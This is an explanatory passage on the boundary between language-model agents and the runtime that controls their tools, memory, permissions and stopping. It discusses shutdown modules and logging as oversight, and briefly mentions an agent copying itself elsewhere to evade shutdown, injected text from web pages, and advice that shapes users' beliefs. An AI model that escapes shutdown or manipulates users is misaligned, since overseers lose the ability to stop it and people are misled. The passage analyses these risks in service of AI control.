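Language-model agents also complicate the claim that no agent in the physical world has a Cartesian split. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that engineers have built one into these agents. The language model produces only text, including requests to use tools. Ordinary software around it, called the runtime, selects which requests to carry out and returns the results as text. The runtime usually also holds the permissions, manages the memory and controls when the agent stops. The paper contrasts this with the brain, where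 prediction, memory and control of the muscles are closely integrated.

The arrangement lets developers log what crosses the boundary, restrict the tools and run risky code in isolation. It also has a place for the small shutdown module that Carey wanted, since a runtime can stop calling the model whatever the model expects to gain by continuing. Carey's warning about detours still applies if the agent can start a copy of itself elsewhere.

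However, this boundary separates the model from its tools, and the user is on the same side as the tools. What she wants reaches the model as text that may have come from her, a web page or accidental keystrokes. An agent that can only write can still change her, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* acknowledges that a system without tools can shape people's beliefs, options and priorities through its advice.

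The boundary also shifts over time. As developers train agents by reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, the model learns when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors, all of which the runtime used to control. According to the paper, this shift will probably continue unless someone deliberately resists it. The agents should become more capable and less sensitive to details of the surrounding software, but outsiders will have fewer places where they can check or stop them.
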